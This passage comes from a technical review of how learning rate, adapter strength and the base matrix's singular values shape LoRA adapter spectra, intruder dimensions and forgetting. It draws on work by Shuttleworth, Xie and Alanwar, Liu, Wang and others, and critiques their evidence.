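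In this model, the effect of a higher learning rate on steepness therefore depends on whether the rate is high enough for noise to dominate and on whether training subtracts a baseline. The theorem covers high rates only up to a limit. A falling effective rank is also not a sign of poor training in this model. After the same number of updates, the high rate gives a lower prediction error than the low rate if training subtracts no baseline, and a higher one if it does.

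The theorem assumes SGD, but Liu and colleagues trained their language-model adapters with Adam and found a similar dependence on the learning rate. Some of the reasoning should carry over, because random signs under Adam also add about η² per step to each squared entry, so the noise term remains quadratic. But Adam takes nearly full-sized steps even where the gradient is tiny and purely noise, so noise might start to dominate at a quite different learning rate.

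### Preventing A from moving

If the product of two growing factors helps make the spectrum steep, holding one factor constant should reduce the effect. In the two-direction example, holding A at 1 changes the equation to dσ/dt = s − σ. The stronger direction's singular value is then exactly twice the weaker one's throughout training, so the ratio never overshoots.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text classification tasks. They gave A random directions, set all its singular values to 1, and froze it, so the singular values of BA were exactly those of B. They then trained only B, with otherwise the same recipe. This produced far fewer intruder dimensions among the leading singular vectors than ordinary LoRA.

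One proposed explanation is that multiplying A and B amplifies the differences between their singular values when their strong directions line up. For example, if both matrices have singular values of 3 and 1, the aligned product has values of 9 and 1. If each matrix's strong direction instead lines up with the other's weak one, the product has values of 3 and 3. Training A and B together encourages their strong directions to line up because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix.

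The experiment doesn't show whether the adapters became flatter or just smaller. Freezing A also removes the quadratic growth, and a weaker direction is less likely to count as an intruder. Shuttleworth and colleagues don't report the size of these updates or the accuracy of the resulting models, but they cite earlier work in which training only B came close to ordinary LoRA, so the adapters probably learned something.

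Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured effective rank, which reflects how evenly the singular values are spread. For rank-768 adapters trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the effective rank was above 100 when α was twice the rank, but below 50 when α was 8. The researchers take this as evidence that high-rank adapters need a large α to use their capacity.

The movement of A may also contribute. The main recipe keeps the product of α and the learning rate constant. If the runs with α = 8 followed the same rule, γη was the same in both settings, and so was the part of the growth that comes from B alone. But the learning rate would have been 192 times higher with α = 8, so A could move much further. Feedback between A and B should then make the spectrum steeper, as observed, but testing this would require varying A's learning rate on its own.

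### Uneven growth in trained adapters

Wang and colleagues measured how fast the rank-one parts of an adapter change during training. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on mathematics problems with AdamW, which gave them 224 adapted matrices. In a typical matrix, the fastest part changed about twice as fast as the slowest. The ratio was at least about four in a tenth of the matrices, and over eight in the most uneven 1%.

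The order emerged within roughly the first 1,000 steps and persisted, with the fast parts accumulating larger contributions. The starting values of A and B alone did not predict which parts would lead. In a separate run on commonsense questions, the slow parts' update directions were about as consistent as those of the fast parts, with average cosine similarities of 0.22 and 0.24, which suggests that noisier gradients alone don't explain why the slow parts lagged.

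These parts are not the singular directions of the adapter product. Two equally large parts that respond to nearly the same input and produce nearly the same output add up to one large singular value. An adapter can therefore have a steep spectrum even if all its parts grow at the same speed, and a twofold difference between parts doesn't translate directly into the shape of the spectrum.

Wang and colleagues compared a rank-32 adapter with full fine-tuning of the same model on about 170,000 commonsense examples. The adapter's effective rank, computed from squared singular values, was 12.7, compared with 27.2 for the best rank-32 approximation of the full fine-tuning update. The last eight of the 32 squared singular values averaged 28% of the size of the leading ones in the full update, but 2% in the adapter.

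The adapter's steepness is unlikely to come from a short run. Training took about 32,000 steps, with three passes through the data in batches of 16. The learning rate peaked at 0.0001 and decayed linearly to zero, so its sum over all steps was about 1.6, five times the sum for O'Neill and colleagues' recipe. The adapter had still not levelled out as in the two-direction example by the end of the run, and it is unclear whether it ever would have.

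The figure of 27.2 somewhat overstates how even the full fine-tuning spectrum is, because the approximation keeps only the 32 strongest directions out of thousands. The top of a long, slowly falling spectrum looks flat even if the whole spectrum isn't. The comparison shows that LoRA did not reproduce the top of the full update, but it varies the training method, not the learning rate, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a different learning rate would close.

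Wang and colleagues also tested a method, AnLR-LoRA, that gives each rank-one part its own learning rate. It raises the rate for slow-growing parts with reliable gradients and lowers it for fast-growing ones, while keeping the average within each matrix the same. This reduced the share of matrices with a concentrated spectrum from 28.1% to 16.3%. Since the average learning rate didn't change, how it is divided among the parts must affect the spectrum's shape.

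In another experiment, they kept ordinary LoRA and added a penalty for steep spectra to the loss. A rank-8 adapter then reached an effective rank of 7.89, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 59.6% to 61.1%. The gain is only about 20 problems out of 1,300, so it is uncertain. But the nearly flat spectrum evidently did not hurt accuracy, so the task did not require the steep spectrum of ordinary adapters.

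Among the 224 matrices in their mathematics run, those whose parts had changed most slowly had the steepest spectra, which counts against the idea that more movement means a steeper spectrum. This would fit a process in which strong directions come first and the others catch up later, as well as the model of Liu and colleagues, where weak noise leaves the spectrum concentrated. However, the matrices also differ in their position and function within the network, and all of them trained at the same learning rate.

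## When a growing adapter direction becomes a new leading direction of the model's weights

An adapter's leading singular value can grow while its direction stays the same. If that direction is unlike those of the base matrix W, the growth alone can create an intruder dimension, because the direction becomes strong enough to rank among the top singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix.

### Adding a random direction to a random matrix

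Suppose W is a large square matrix of independent random entries, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2. The adapter adds θuvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors and θ is the strength of the update. The vector u would become the new leading direction once θ exceeded 2, the largest singular value of W, if W sent v to zero and produced no output along u.

The change happens at θ = 1 because W already stretches a typical input such as v to a length of about 1. The adapter adds an output of length θ in a nearly perpendicular direction. If θ is 1.5, the combined output has length √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80. Tilting the input slightly towards inputs that W sends along u raises this to 2.17, which is more than the base matrix alone can produce. In general, for θ above 1, the new leading singular value is θ + 1/θ, and the cosine between the new leading vector and u is √(1 − 1/θ²).

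| Strength θ | Leading singular value | Cosine of leading vector with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

Below the critical strength, the addition barely changes the leading directions. Just above it, the new leading vector is partly u and partly a mixture of small contributions from many base directions. As θ grows, the vector turns towards u, which stays fixed. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruder vectors change direction while their singular values rose during training. Some of that turning could occur even if the adapter's direction were fixed.

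### A threshold from the base matrix's singular values

Trained weight matrices are not random. They usually have a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, work out the critical strength for such matrices from their actual singular values. They start from an exact equation. If W is square, any singular value λ of W + θuvᵀ that lies above the base matrix's range satisfies

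(X − 1/θ)² = Φu · Φv

where

Φu = Σ (u·ui)² λ/(λ² − σi²)

Φv = Σ (v·vi)² λ/(λ² − σi²)

X = Σ (u·ui)(v·vi) σi/(λ² − σi²)

Here σi, ui and vi are the singular values and vectors of W. Solving this equation requires the overlap of the adapter's direction with every base direction, which nobody knows before training. Xie and Alanwar therefore assume that the adapter's direction is in generic position. For a random unit vector in n dimensions, each squared overlap is about 1/n, and the products in X have random signs and cancel. Φu and Φv then both become

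φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ/(λ² − σi²)

and the equation reduces to φ(λ) = 1/θ. Since φ falls as λ moves up and away from the spectrum, a weak addition gives a solution barely above σ1(W), and a stronger one gives a solution further out. If z0 is the point just above σ1(W) at which a new value counts as separate, the critical strength is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z0)

For a rectangular matrix, φ is the average over its p singular values, c is the ratio of its shorter side to its longer side, and

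θ̄ = 1/√( φ(z0) · [cφ(z0) + (1 − c)/z0] )

Every term in the average is at least 1/z0, so θ̄ cannot exceed z0. If W has one large singular value and the rest are small, θ̄ is close to z0, and the simple guess that the adapter's singular value must exceed σ1(W) is nearly right. The more singular values W has close to σ1(W), the lower θ̄ is. For the random matrix above, θ̄ is half of σ1(W).

The threshold for a particular adapter follows by division. Multiplying a finished adapter by a factor s brings its leading singular value to the critical strength at

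s* = θ̄ / (γσ1(BA))

The adapter as trained has s = 1, so the law predicts an intruder when s* is below 1. Suppose θ̄ is 10 for some weight matrix and the adapter product has a leading singular value of 4. Then s* is 10/4 = 2.5, and there should be no intruder. If a higher learning rate had raised the leading singular value to 12 without changing the corresponding direction, s* would be 10/12 ≈ 0.83, and an intruder should appear.

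The critical strength can vary a lot between neighbouring matrices. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Across the 64 experts in one layer, the largest θ̄ was 2.6 times the smallest. Adapters with the same leading singular value could therefore produce an intruder in one expert and none in another.

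### Where to evaluate the formula

The formula gives θ̄ = 0 exactly at σ1(W), because φ is infinite there. Xie and Alanwar therefore set z0 = σ1(W)(1 + δ) with a small positive δ, whose value the theory does not determine. To test how much this choice matters, they varied δ from 0.0001 to 0.03 and divided the largest resulting θ̄ by the smallest. They had decided beforehand to abandon the prediction if the median ratio exceeded 10. The median ratio was 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. An artificial spectrum with half its singular values packed within 0.5% of the top had a ratio of 22.7, so it has no meaningful threshold.

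A ratio above 2 is still considerable, given that Xie and Alanwar count a prediction as successful if it is within a factor of two. Most of the variation probably comes from σ1(W). In a square matrix with 4,096 singular values, the largest alone adds 1.2/σ1(W) to φ when δ is 0.0001, but only 0.004/σ1(W) when δ is 0.03. The others together add about 1/σ1(W) if they are all small, so the ratio is then about 2.3, whatever the details of the spectrum. The similar medians across models, which Xie and Alanwar record as a regularity of pretrained weights, may therefore mostly reflect the size of the matrices. The two models with higher ratios have smaller matrices, for which the same calculation gives higher values.

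Another choice is whether the prediction starts from the largest singular value (the "full edge") or sets aside any isolated large values and starts just above the rest (the "bulk edge"). An intruder only has to rank among the top ten singular vectors, so it can appear without exceeding a few isolated large values. In the attention output matrices of the model OLMo-2, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the bulk edge, and intruders typically appeared at about a third of the strength predicted from the full edge. Xie and Alanwar had nevertheless chosen the full edge for their main results.

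### How well the threshold predicts intruders

The main test used 18 adapters for seven base models. Four of the models were ordinary transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The others were OLMoE, the encoder-decoder model FLAN-T5-XL, and Mamba, which has no attention mechanism. Xie and Alanwar trained each adapter for 1,000 steps with AdamW, at a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a rank of 16 or 256. For every adapted matrix, they then multiplied the adapter by each of 25 values of s spanning a factor of 100. The measured threshold was the first value at which an intruder appeared, with k = 10 and ε = 0.5.

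Over 9,840 such scans, 82.2% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the measured threshold, against a pass mark of 70% that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance. This percentage is averaged over adapters, so OLMoE doesn't dominate it despite accounting for nearly two thirds of the scans. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.74), against a pass mark of 0.60. Results were similar, at 81% and 0.74, for six adapters that other people had trained by unknown recipes and published online.

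The law also did well at identifying which matrices had an intruder at s = 1. Its mean AUC was 0.89 over the 14 adapters that had matrices both with and without intruders, meaning that it ranked a matrix with an intruder above one without about 89% of the time.

These figures look less impressive next to some simpler predictions, which Xie and Alanwar also report.

| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
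|---|---|---|
| Critical strength θ̄, full edge | 82% | 0.66 |
| σ1(W) in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| One constant per adapter, set after scanning | 83% | none |
| Geometric mean of full-edge and bulk-edge predictions | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant is the median of the thresholds that the scans found for that adapter, so it can't predict a threshold before the scans are run. Its score shows that thresholds within an adapter are close together, which makes it easy to get within a factor of two. The simple rule based on σ1(W) ranks the matrices slightly better than θ̄ does. The full-edge formula mainly adds a more accurate absolute level.

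The combination in the last row does much better, but Xie and Alanwar chose it after seeing how the two edges behaved on these 18 adapters. They did not use the six external adapters to choose it, and it reached 99.7% on those, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This result is the best evidence that the theory captures more about real weight matrices than a typical value.

Neither the rank correlation nor the AUC isolates the contribution of the base matrix. Predicted and measured thresholds both fall when the adapter's leading singular value rises, so any rule that divides by that value would have some of the same success. The size of the update may therefore explain much of the difference between matrices with intruders and matrices without them.

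With the same training recipe at rank 256, none of OLMo-2's matrices had an intruder, compared with 8% to 17% for Qwen and Llama, 45% for Mamba and 91% for Mistral. Intruder counts are therefore a poor guide to how hard someone trained an adapter unless the base model is the same. For a fixed base matrix, θ̄ doesn't change, so whether an intruder appears depends only on the adapter's strength and direction. The learning-rate series in the same paper, covered in the next section, directly tests the effect of strength.

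### Why real intruders arrive early

Intruders tend to appear at a lower strength than the full-edge formula predicts, typically by a factor of 1.2 for Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 for Llama and OLMo-2. The measured threshold was below the prediction in 22 of 24 adapters. The spacing of the tested values of s can't explain this, because it can only raise the measured threshold. In a larger collection of 53 adapters, a matrix had a 50% chance of containing an intruder once its adapter's leading singular value reached 0.85 times θ̄. For Mistral alone, the 50% point was 0.61 times θ̄.

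Xie and Alanwar trace most of the discrepancy to two causes. Over 3,992 scans, the median ratio of measured to predicted threshold was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when they replaced the generic overlaps in Φu and Φv with the measured overlaps of the adapter's leading direction. It rose to 0.95 when they also considered the adapter's other directions and took the first to cross the threshold. Any of the sixteen directions in a rank-16 adapter can produce an intruder, and the first to do so is not always the strongest. The term X was positive exactly half the time, and including it made the predictions worse.

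Xie and Alanwar call the early arrival "anti-alignment bias", which is a little misleading. The strongest base directions carry the most weight in Φu and Φv, so a correction that lowers the predicted threshold implies that the adapter's leading direction overlaps with them more than a random direction would. A slight overlap makes it easier for the new direction to rise above the spectrum, because the base matrix adds to its strength. The overlap can be many times the random level and still be far too small to prevent the resulting direction from counting as an intruder.

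### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in any number of directions, and the critical strength applies to each direction separately. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as their adapters. Measured by participation ratio, the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions for Qwen and 345 for Llama. Outside the base matrix's top directions, the strongest part of the update had a median strength of 0.005θ̄ for Qwen and 0.008θ̄ for Llama, 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold. All 420 matrices were below the threshold, and at most 0.5% of them had an intruder.

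Very high-rank LoRA behaves similarly. Unlike in lower-rank adapters, Shuttleworth and colleagues found no intruders in a rank-2,048 adapter for LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics.

The spread of the update across many directions is probably not the whole explanation, however. If an update has a participation ratio of 385, its Frobenius norm is at most √385, or about 20, times its leading singular value. If that leading value is 0.005θ̄ for Qwen, the Frobenius norm of the update is at most about 0.1θ̄. Even if full fine-tuning had put the entire change into one direction, that direction would have been about ten times too weak. The same calculation for Llama gives a bound of about 0.15θ̄.

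So either most of the update's strength lay in the base matrix's top directions, which the measurement leaves out, or full fine-tuning changed the weights much less than LoRA did. The second is plausible because full fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate, but Xie and Alanwar describe the energy of the two kinds of update as comparable, which would favour the first. Either way, LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in more than how concentrated their updates are.

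### Stronger or more foreign?

The number of intruders can rise during training without the adapter's direction becoming less similar to those of the base weights. The adapter's direction may have been unlike any base direction from the start, because the sign patterns in B after the first step need not match individual singular vectors of W. If further training only lengthens the columns of B, the intruder count goes from zero to one when the adapter's leading singular value passes the threshold.

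Testing whether harder training makes an adapter's directions less similar to those of W requires comparing the singular vectors of ΔW itself with those of W, which doesn't depend on the adapter's size. The intruder definition compares W + ΔW with W, so its result always depends on both the adapter's size and how much its directions differ from W's.

The base model's leading directions could mix with one another well before an intruder appears, so an intruder count of zero doesn't show that they stayed in place. Classical theory guarantees that a group of leading directions stays roughly in place if the update is weaker than half the gap between their singular values and the next one down. Xie and Alanwar had planned to rely on this guarantee if at least 30% of matrices met the condition. None of the 9,840 scans did, because the gaps in real weight matrices are so small.

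### Adapters can also align with the base matrix's main directions

The generic-position assumption treats an adapter as indifferent to the base matrix's directions, and there is some evidence that trained adapters are not. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. They measured how much of a value matrix's leading input direction, v1, lies within the r-dimensional space of inputs that the adapter responds to:

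alignment = (n/r) · ‖projection of v1 onto the adapter's input space‖²

A random space has an expected score of 1. Trained adapters consistently scored higher, and at ranks 8 and 32 the score increased during training. The rows of A determine the adapter's input space, so the increase must come from changes in A.

Low-rank adapters appear to respond especially strongly to v1, but this may be partly because the score can't exceed n/r. In 1,024 dimensions, that limit is 128 at rank 8 but only 2 at rank 512, where the adapter responds to half of the input dimensions.

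Liu and colleagues describe a related finding from SDC-LoRA, another recent method. The experiments started with adapters that MiLoRA had placed in the base matrix's weakest directions, where they should do the least damage. Training still moved the updates towards the strongest directions, and shrinking the parts of the gradient that pointed that way reduced forgetting. If this drift is common, longer training could bring an adapter's directions closer to the base matrix's strongest ones even as it adds intruders.

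Xie and Alanwar argue that, despite the apparent conflict, these results can coexist with the account of intruders as foreign directions, because alignment with v1 and the strength at which an intruder appears are different measurements. The small overlap with v1 supports their argument. For a rank-16 adapter in 4,096 dimensions, an alignment score of 10 means that the closest direction in the adapter's input space has a cosine of only 0.20 with v1. Koubbi and colleagues also look at the input side, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues count intruders on the output side. An adapter could respond to an input that the base model already treats as important and produce an output unlike any the base model usually produces.

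An adapter update much more closely aligned with the base matrix's top directions would produce no intruders. In an experiment with synthetic updates, Xie and Alanwar found that additions along those directions produced no intruders at any strength.

It is less clear whether alignment is harmful. Koubbi and colleagues think interference with the leading direction causes forgetting, but their score doesn't show whether an adapter strengthens the model's response to that direction or diverts it elsewhere. In their simplified model of attention, strengthening the response makes the model's behaviour more stable, and diverting the response makes the behaviour less stable.

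Two proposed remedies for forgetting reflect this disagreement. *OPLoRA* (2025) keeps the update out of the base matrix's top k directions, on the grounds that they contain the most important knowledge. *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) instead keeps the update inside the space spanned by the base matrix's output directions, so that it can't introduce directions from outside that space. VeFA's space includes roughly the top two thirds of the directions, so an update confined to the middle of the spectrum, below the top k, could satisfy both rules.

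### The number of intruders and their energy

Wang, Gu and Huang also split LoRA updates for the language model RoBERTa into a part inside that space and a part outside it. The inside part was larger, but the outside part was still substantial and grew in the later layers, particularly in the query matrices, which help determine which tokens the model attends to. A larger outside part did not always mean more intruders. Some layers had a moderate number of intruders with a lot of energy (squared strength), while others had more intruders with less energy.

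Their definition of an intruder is stricter than Shuttleworth and colleagues'. A direction qualifies only if almost none of it lies inside the space, which rules out blends of strong base directions. This requirement also rules out random directions, because the space has two thirds of all the dimensions and would therefore contain about two thirds of a random direction's squared length. A random update would also lie mostly inside the space, so the larger inside part of the LoRA update is not evidence that LoRA is biased toward the base model's directions.

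The mismatch between the number of intruders and their energy does carry over to the other definition. One intruder of strength 10 has more energy than twenty of strength 2, since 10² is 100 and 20 × 2² is 80. Once a direction has passed the threshold, further training can increase its energy without changing the count. The count changes with the adapter's strength mainly near the threshold, so two adapters that are both well above it or both well below it could have similar counts despite a large difference in strength.

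## Experiments that vary the learning rate

Comparing adapters that share a base model and differ only in learning rate shows how the learning rate affects their size, shape and direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues, and later Xie and Alanwar, ran these learning-rate sweeps and counted intruder dimensions, which depend on both an adapter's size and its direction. Liu and colleagues tracked effective rank, which depends only on shape.

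### More intruders at similar accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues reported the first of these results in 2024. They trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-base on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence implies the other. The runs differed only in learning rate, and each made up to five passes through the data. During training, they counted intruder dimensions and measured test accuracy. They also measured forgetting as the model's error in predicting hidden words in text similar to its original training data.

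Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, but after five passes all the adapters had similar accuracy. At the higher rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although it usually forgets less.

The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971. The correlation with accuracy was −0.34, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). That correlation and p-value together imply about 15 measurements, which would fit three runs measured after each of five passes. Measurements from the same run are not independent, because intruders and forgetting both build up during training. Both also increase with the learning rate, so the 0.971 correlation does not show that one causes the other. Fifteen measurements are also too few to rule out a fairly strong negative relationship between intruders and accuracy. The correlation between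 intruders and forgetting was weaker, at 0.59, for a set of LLaMA2-7B adapters that differed in rank, data and training length.

The sweep left out low learning rates, at which Shuttleworth and colleagues say training converges more slowly and has difficulty reaching the same accuracy. The result shows that some learning rates that work equally well for the task produce very different numbers of intruder dimensions. It doesn't show that one can keep lowering the rate without slowing convergence or reducing accuracy.

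These were also long runs. The paper's usual recipe sets a peak learning rate of 0.00015 at this rank. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so five passes in batches of 16 take about 123,000 steps. Summed over those steps, the learning rates come to about 9, compared with 0.1 for Xie and Alanwar's standard recipe.

People who look only at training loss and accuracy have little reason to notice such differences. O'Neill and colleagues trained adapters for nine models on four datasets, at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003. Among the runs that improved on the base model, the learning rate explained at most 7% of the variation in final validation loss, while the choice of dataset explained 56% to 87%. The exception was the top rate, where 38 runs failed to improve on the base model. Below that rate, two competent people could choose learning rates that differ severalfold, get similar losses,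 and end up with adapters of quite different sizes.

### Six learning rates on Mistral-7B

Xie and Alanwar tested a wider range of learning rates on a larger model. They trained rank-256 adapters for Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps each, at six peak rates from 0.000025 to 0.0008. For each adapter, they recorded the share of weight matrices with an intruder dimension. They also measured each matrix's threshold, which is the factor by which the trained adapter must be multiplied for an intruder dimension to appear. A median threshold below 1 means that more than half of the matrices already have an intruder dimension.

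| Peak learning rate | Matrices with an intruder | Median threshold | Implied σ1, relative to 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.00005 | 3% | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 27% | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| 0.0002 | 91% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.0004 | 93% | about 0.16 | about 4 |
| 0.0008 | 100% | about 0.20 | about 3 |

Xie and Alanwar state the median thresholds for learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002. For each adapter, they also give the multiplier at which the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text first exceeded 1.5 times its original value, and the ratio of that multiplier to the median threshold. Dividing the multiplier by the ratio gives the other four thresholds.

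The last column of the table is inferred from the thresholds. If two adapters for the same matrix have the same directions, their thresholds are inversely proportional to their leading singular values (σ1). Halving the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 raised the median threshold from 0.65 to 1.49, which implies that σ1 fell by a factor of about 2.3, slightly more than the factor of 2 by which the learning rate fell.

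That factor is approximate because the multipliers that Xie and Alanwar tested were 21% apart. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.8, a range that includes an exactly proportional fall. They also did not keep the weights of the adapter trained at 0.0001, which makes a direct check difficult. The two adapters' directions may have differed, or the lower rate may have changed how much the weaker singular values contributed to the first intruder. Chance differences between runs are less of a concern, because a matrix's threshold typically varied by only about 20% when they retrained the Mistral adapter at 0.0002 with two other random seeds.

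As the learning rate rises eightfold, from 0.000025 to 0.0002, the implied σ1 rises about 6.5-fold, so the relationship is close to proportional. The next doubling, to 0.0004, roughly quadruples σ1. This would be expected if training had begun to change A by as much as its initial size, so that both A and B grew with the learning rate. But the adapters trained at 0.0004 and 0.0008 had probably damaged the model badly. Both pushed perplexity past 1.5 times its original value even when scaled to a tenth of their trained strength or less. Unstable training could also explain why σ1 did not grow further at 0.0008.

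The share of matrices with intruders rises very unevenly as σ1 grows. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 roughly doubles σ1 and increases the share by 64 percentage points. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0004 roughly quadruples σ1 but increases the share by only 2 points, because most matrices have already passed their thresholds.

### What the higher rate bought

Halving the learning rate did not hurt the Mistral adapter's performance on its task. The adapter solved 68.8% of 500 grade-school mathematics problems at the lower rate and 64.6% at the higher rate, a difference that could be due to chance. It also predicted held-out task text slightly better at the lower rate, with a perplexity of 1.318 instead of 1.427.

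The lower learning rate preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. Fine-tuning at 0.0002 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.71, compared with only 1.12 at 0.0001. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the original model scored 62.6%, the adapter trained at the higher rate 53.4%, and the one trained at the lower rate 59.0%.

As a control, Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Qwen2.5-7B, whose rank-256 adapter was already below half the typical threshold. Task perplexity stayed at 1.206, accuracy on the mathematics problems went from 83.8% to 83.0%, and HellaSwag accuracy went from 59.8% to 59.6%. Wikipedia perplexity rose by 0.14 instead of 0.35. They conclude that halving the rate does not help a model this far below its thresholds.

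That is reasonable in absolute terms, since a rise of 0.35 is small. But halving the learning rate removed 60% of Qwen's perplexity rise, not far below the 76% it removed for Mistral. Some forgetting therefore seems to depend on the learning rate even when most matrices have no intruder. Crossing the threshold may make forgetting much worse, but forgetting may also occur without it.

Qwen can also develop intruders. With a standard rank-64 adapter, 1% of its matrices had one, but the share rose to 66% when Xie and Alanwar divided α by √r instead of r, which makes the scaling factor γ larger. The control's result therefore depends on how strong the Qwen adapter was to begin with.

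### Whether the learning rate also changes direction

Xie and Alanwar's sweep suggests that intruders increase mostly because the adapters get stronger, not because their directions become more foreign. Their formula assumes generic position at every learning rate. At the five learning rates with published figures, it predicted 82% to 84% of thresholds to within a factor of two. If higher rates had made the directions much more foreign, the formula would probably have become less accurate as the rate rose.

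Changes smaller than a factor of two are still possible, though. A drift that lowered every threshold by 20% would hardly affect that percentage. An adapter that starts out close to random also can't become much less similar to the base directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already unlike all of them.

Experiments that reduce α also support the explanation based on adapter strength. Xie and Alanwar used their formula to cap α separately for each of Mistral's matrices, so that the finished adapter would stay below the critical strength. This reduced the perplexity rise from 4.71 to 1.77, again without harming task performance. Lowering α by the same amount for every matrix worked about equally well. Anything that weakens the finished adapter, including a lower learning rate, therefore seems to have a similar effect.

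None of these experiments directly compares the singular vectors of ΔW with those of W at different learning rates. The evidence that a higher learning rate makes an adapter larger is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the adapter's singular vectors less similar to those of W.

### Effective rank at four learning rates

Liu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters with Adam for eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, at learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. They used training data from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones. To measure the shape of the singular value spectrum, they tracked the average effective rank, computed from squared singular values, during training.

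The experiments compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward.

In supervised fine-tuning, effective rank fell at the lowest and highest learning rates, so the spectrum got steeper. At the two intermediate rates, effective rank began to rise after about 25 steps, so the spectrum got flatter. Under GRPO, effective rank fell at all four rates. The results were similar on both datasets and when A started at zero and B at random values instead of the reverse.

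Liu and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate set of runs at the same four learning rates. The table shows the overall trend in effective rank alongside the GSM8K accuracy of one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B.

| Learning rate | Effective rank, supervised | Accuracy, supervised | Effective rank, GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | falls | 32.4% | falls | 27.0% |
| 0.00005 | rises after about step 25 | 43.0% | falls | 42.4% |
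| 0.0005 | rises after about step 25 | 42.7% | falls | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | falls | 0.6% | falls | 0.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning ruined the model at the highest learning rate, and GRPO ruined it at the two highest. The other models in these runs also collapsed at those two rates under GRPO. The fall in effective rank where training collapsed may be a symptom of that failure, so it is weak evidence about ordinary adapters. Effective rank fell at every rate under GRPO, but only two of those rates produced a working model.

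The most informative row is the one for a learning rate of 0.00005, where both methods reached about the same accuracy. At that rate, supervised fine-tuning flattened the spectrum and GRPO made it steeper. Among the rates at which supervised fine-tuning worked, effective rank fell at the lowest and rose at the two higher ones. In this experiment, a higher learning rate went with a flatter spectrum, as long as it wasn't high enough to break the model.

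The spectrum stopped getting steeper and began to flatten after roughly 25 steps at both 0.00005 and 0.0005. In the example with two directions, the spectrum makes the same turn, but the timing depends on the summed learning rate. If the adapters at the lowest rate were just at an earlier stage of that process, the turn should have come about ten times sooner at 0.0005 than at 0.00005. The similar timing fits better with the account in which gradient noise spreads the spectrum out once the learning rate is high enough, although "about 25 steps" is too imprecise to settle the question.

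A trend during training is also only indirect evidence of how finished adapters compare. The learning rate changes only the scale of the adapter product at Adam's first step, so runs with the same seed and data start at the same effective rank. The adapter whose effective rank rises should usually end up with a flatter spectrum than the one whose effective rank falls, but a drop before step 25 could offset some of the later rise.

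### Why supervised fine-tuning and GRPO differ

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues added two intermediate settings and changed one factor at a time.

| Setting | Answers used in training | Weight of each answer | Effective rank at intermediate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers | 1 | rises |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | The model's own, written beforehand | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | rises |
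| RFT with a baseline | The same as in RFT | The RFT weight minus the group's average | falls |
| GRPO | The model's own, written during training | As above, with limits on each update | falls |

Subtracting the group's average reward changed the pattern. Replacing the reference answers with the model's own did not, and neither did switching from stored answers to fresh ones.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. In RFT, the two correct answers have a weight of 1 and the other six have no effect. The average reward is 0.25, so subtracting it gives the correct answers a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones a weight of −0.25. Training now also pushes the model away from its wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct, every weight becomes zero and the problem has no effect on training.

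Subtracting the baseline cancels much of what the answers in a group have in common, which is the mechanism in the simplified model that Liu and colleagues analyse. It also brings wrong answers into training and removes the problems that the model always gets right. The experiment shows that the subtraction as a whole reverses the trend in effective rank, but it does not show which of these effects is responsible.

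Liu and colleagues also measured how fast an adapter's directions change by comparing the space spanned by its output-side singular vectors at step 5 with the space they spanned at later steps. At low learning rates, this space rotated much faster under GRPO and RFT with a baseline than under supervised fine-tuning and plain RFT. The gap narrowed as the learning rate increased.

The input side generally rotated less, because A starts with random directions and at first changes little relative to its size, while B starts at zero and gets its directions from training. When A started at zero instead, the input side rotated more. This measurement compares an adapter with its own earlier state, not with the base matrix, so an adapter that rotates fast could be moving either towards or away from directions the base matrix already uses.

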